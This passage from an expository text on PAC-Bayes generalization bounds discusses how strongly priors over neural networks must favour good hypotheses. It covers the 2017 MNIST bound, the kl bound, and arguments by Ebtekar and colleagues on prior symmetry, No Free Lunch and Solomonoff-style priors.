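The 2017 experiment shows how strong this preference is. The posterior for the smaller network in the earlier table had a training error of 0.028 and a divergence of 5,144 nats. Networks drawn from the same posterior hardly differ in their error, so the prior must give networks with about that error a probability of at least e^−5,200 or so. If the labels of the 55,000 images are random, the probability that any fixed network has an error this low is about e^−31,100. The probability that any prior gives to such networks, averaged over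 random labellings, is therefore also about e^−31,100. So a prior of Gaussian noise around random starting weights gives networks with this error at least e^25,900 times as much probability on the real labels as it does on average on random ones.

That number is a substantial fact about neural networks. The PAC-Bayes bound turns it into a guarantee but doesn't explain why the preference exists. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learned priors, where the prior's centre already does well on new data before the posterior is chosen. They add that a test bound was tighter than the certificate in 13 of 14 published cases. They also argue that the tight bounds obtained with priors favouring compressible networks are evidence for compression more than for PAC-Bayes. They propose building theories of what makes a predictor reliable into the bound itself.

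They also estimate how much the prior must favour good hypotheses. For a certificate of 0.015 from the simplest bound, with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, the prior must give a probability of at least 5 × 10^−12 to hypotheses with a training error below about 1.7%. They consider this demanding, because even a prior that sorted the MNIST images perfectly into 20 clusters, two for each digit, and labelled the clusters at random would label every cluster correctly with probability only 10^−20.

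Most of this difficulty comes from the simplest bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect a tighter bound to require less, and the kl bound does require far less. Under it, restricting the prior to hypotheses without training errors gives a posterior with a certificate of 0.015 even if those hypotheses have a prior probability of only 10^−390. The 20-cluster prior would give a certificate of 0.0009. Their theorem about the distribution of training losses still holds for the kl bound, but a prior can give good hypotheses very little probability and still produce a good certificate.

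### Transforming the prior and the posterior together

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, go further and argue that the bounds don't favour any kind of hypothesis. Applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior doesn't change the KL divergence, so the penalty stays the same. They point out a similar property of the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of two-label classifiers is. If we choose a labelling f and flip every classifier's answer wherever f is 1, the VC dimension stays the same, however complicated f is.

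Applying this flip to the 2017 posterior and prior, with f a coin toss for each possible image, leaves the divergence at 5,144 nats. But the flipped networks get about half of the real labels wrong, so the bound rises from 0.161 to about 0.71, which is useless. The flip therefore preserves the limit on the gap between training and population loss, but not the limit on the population loss itself. If we flip the labels as well, the bound returns to 0.161. The flipped prior thus gives the same bound on the scrambled task as the original prior gives on the real one, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either prior.

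A learner can't use this symmetry after seeing the data, because the prior is already fixed. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, where the three observed values are 4 ↦ 4, 8 ↦ 8 and 11 ↦ 11. The function x fits them and predicts 0 at 0. With arithmetic modulo 19, so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which predicts 9 at 0. The first belongs to the family of straight lines and the second to the family of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, each of which has 361 members. Under a uniform prior over its own family, each function has a divergence of ln 361, or 5.9 nats, so the two functions have the same bound.

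With three examples both bounds are vacuous. If we had instead fixed both priors in advance and then drawn 30 inputs at random, with x as the true function, the prior over lines would give a bound of about 0.3. Every cubic in the other family agrees with x on at most three of the 19 inputs, so the training error would be high and the bound for that family's prior would be vacuous. We can thus tell from a high training loss that a prior was unsuitable, but only if someone has already proposed that prior.

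A learner that starts from a prior with no preferences, such as the uniform prior over all labellings of the fish pictures, learns nothing. The kl bound for that prior is 0.5, the error rate of guessing, up to a small term that vanishes as the sample grows. This is the PAC-Bayes form of a No Free Lunch theorem. Ebtekar and colleagues use such theorems to argue that every successful learner starts with an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that doesn't come from the data. They argue that appealing to past successes doesn't help, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty.

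They propose a version of Solomonoff's prior in which the programs can use all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data, which no available method could have produced. They don't claim that the world is simple. The theorem applies to the logarithmic loss but not to the error count. The prior is uncomputable, so it is more a standard of comparison than a method.

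They also cite a possible source of the preference that PAC-Bayes does not explain. Gon Buzaglo and others proved in 2024 that a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space corresponds to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. If such functions closely match real labels, a Gaussian prior over weights will favour them without being designed to.

### What the guarantee justifies

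The guarantee holds for every prior fixed without the data, but the size of the bound depends on the prior. The theorem therefore justifies relying on a predictor once its bound is known to be small, but gives no reason to expect a small bound beforehand. That expectation has to come from knowledge of the problem or from an architecture whose bias happens to suit the problem.

Someone who is unsure which prior is right can take a union bound over many of them, which loosens the bound only slightly. The list of priors can even be infinite if their shares of δ shrink along it, as in Solomonoff's prior, where longer programs receive smaller shares. But an infinite list can't give every prior an equal share, so its order expresses a preference, and whoever draws it up has to choose that order before seeing the data.
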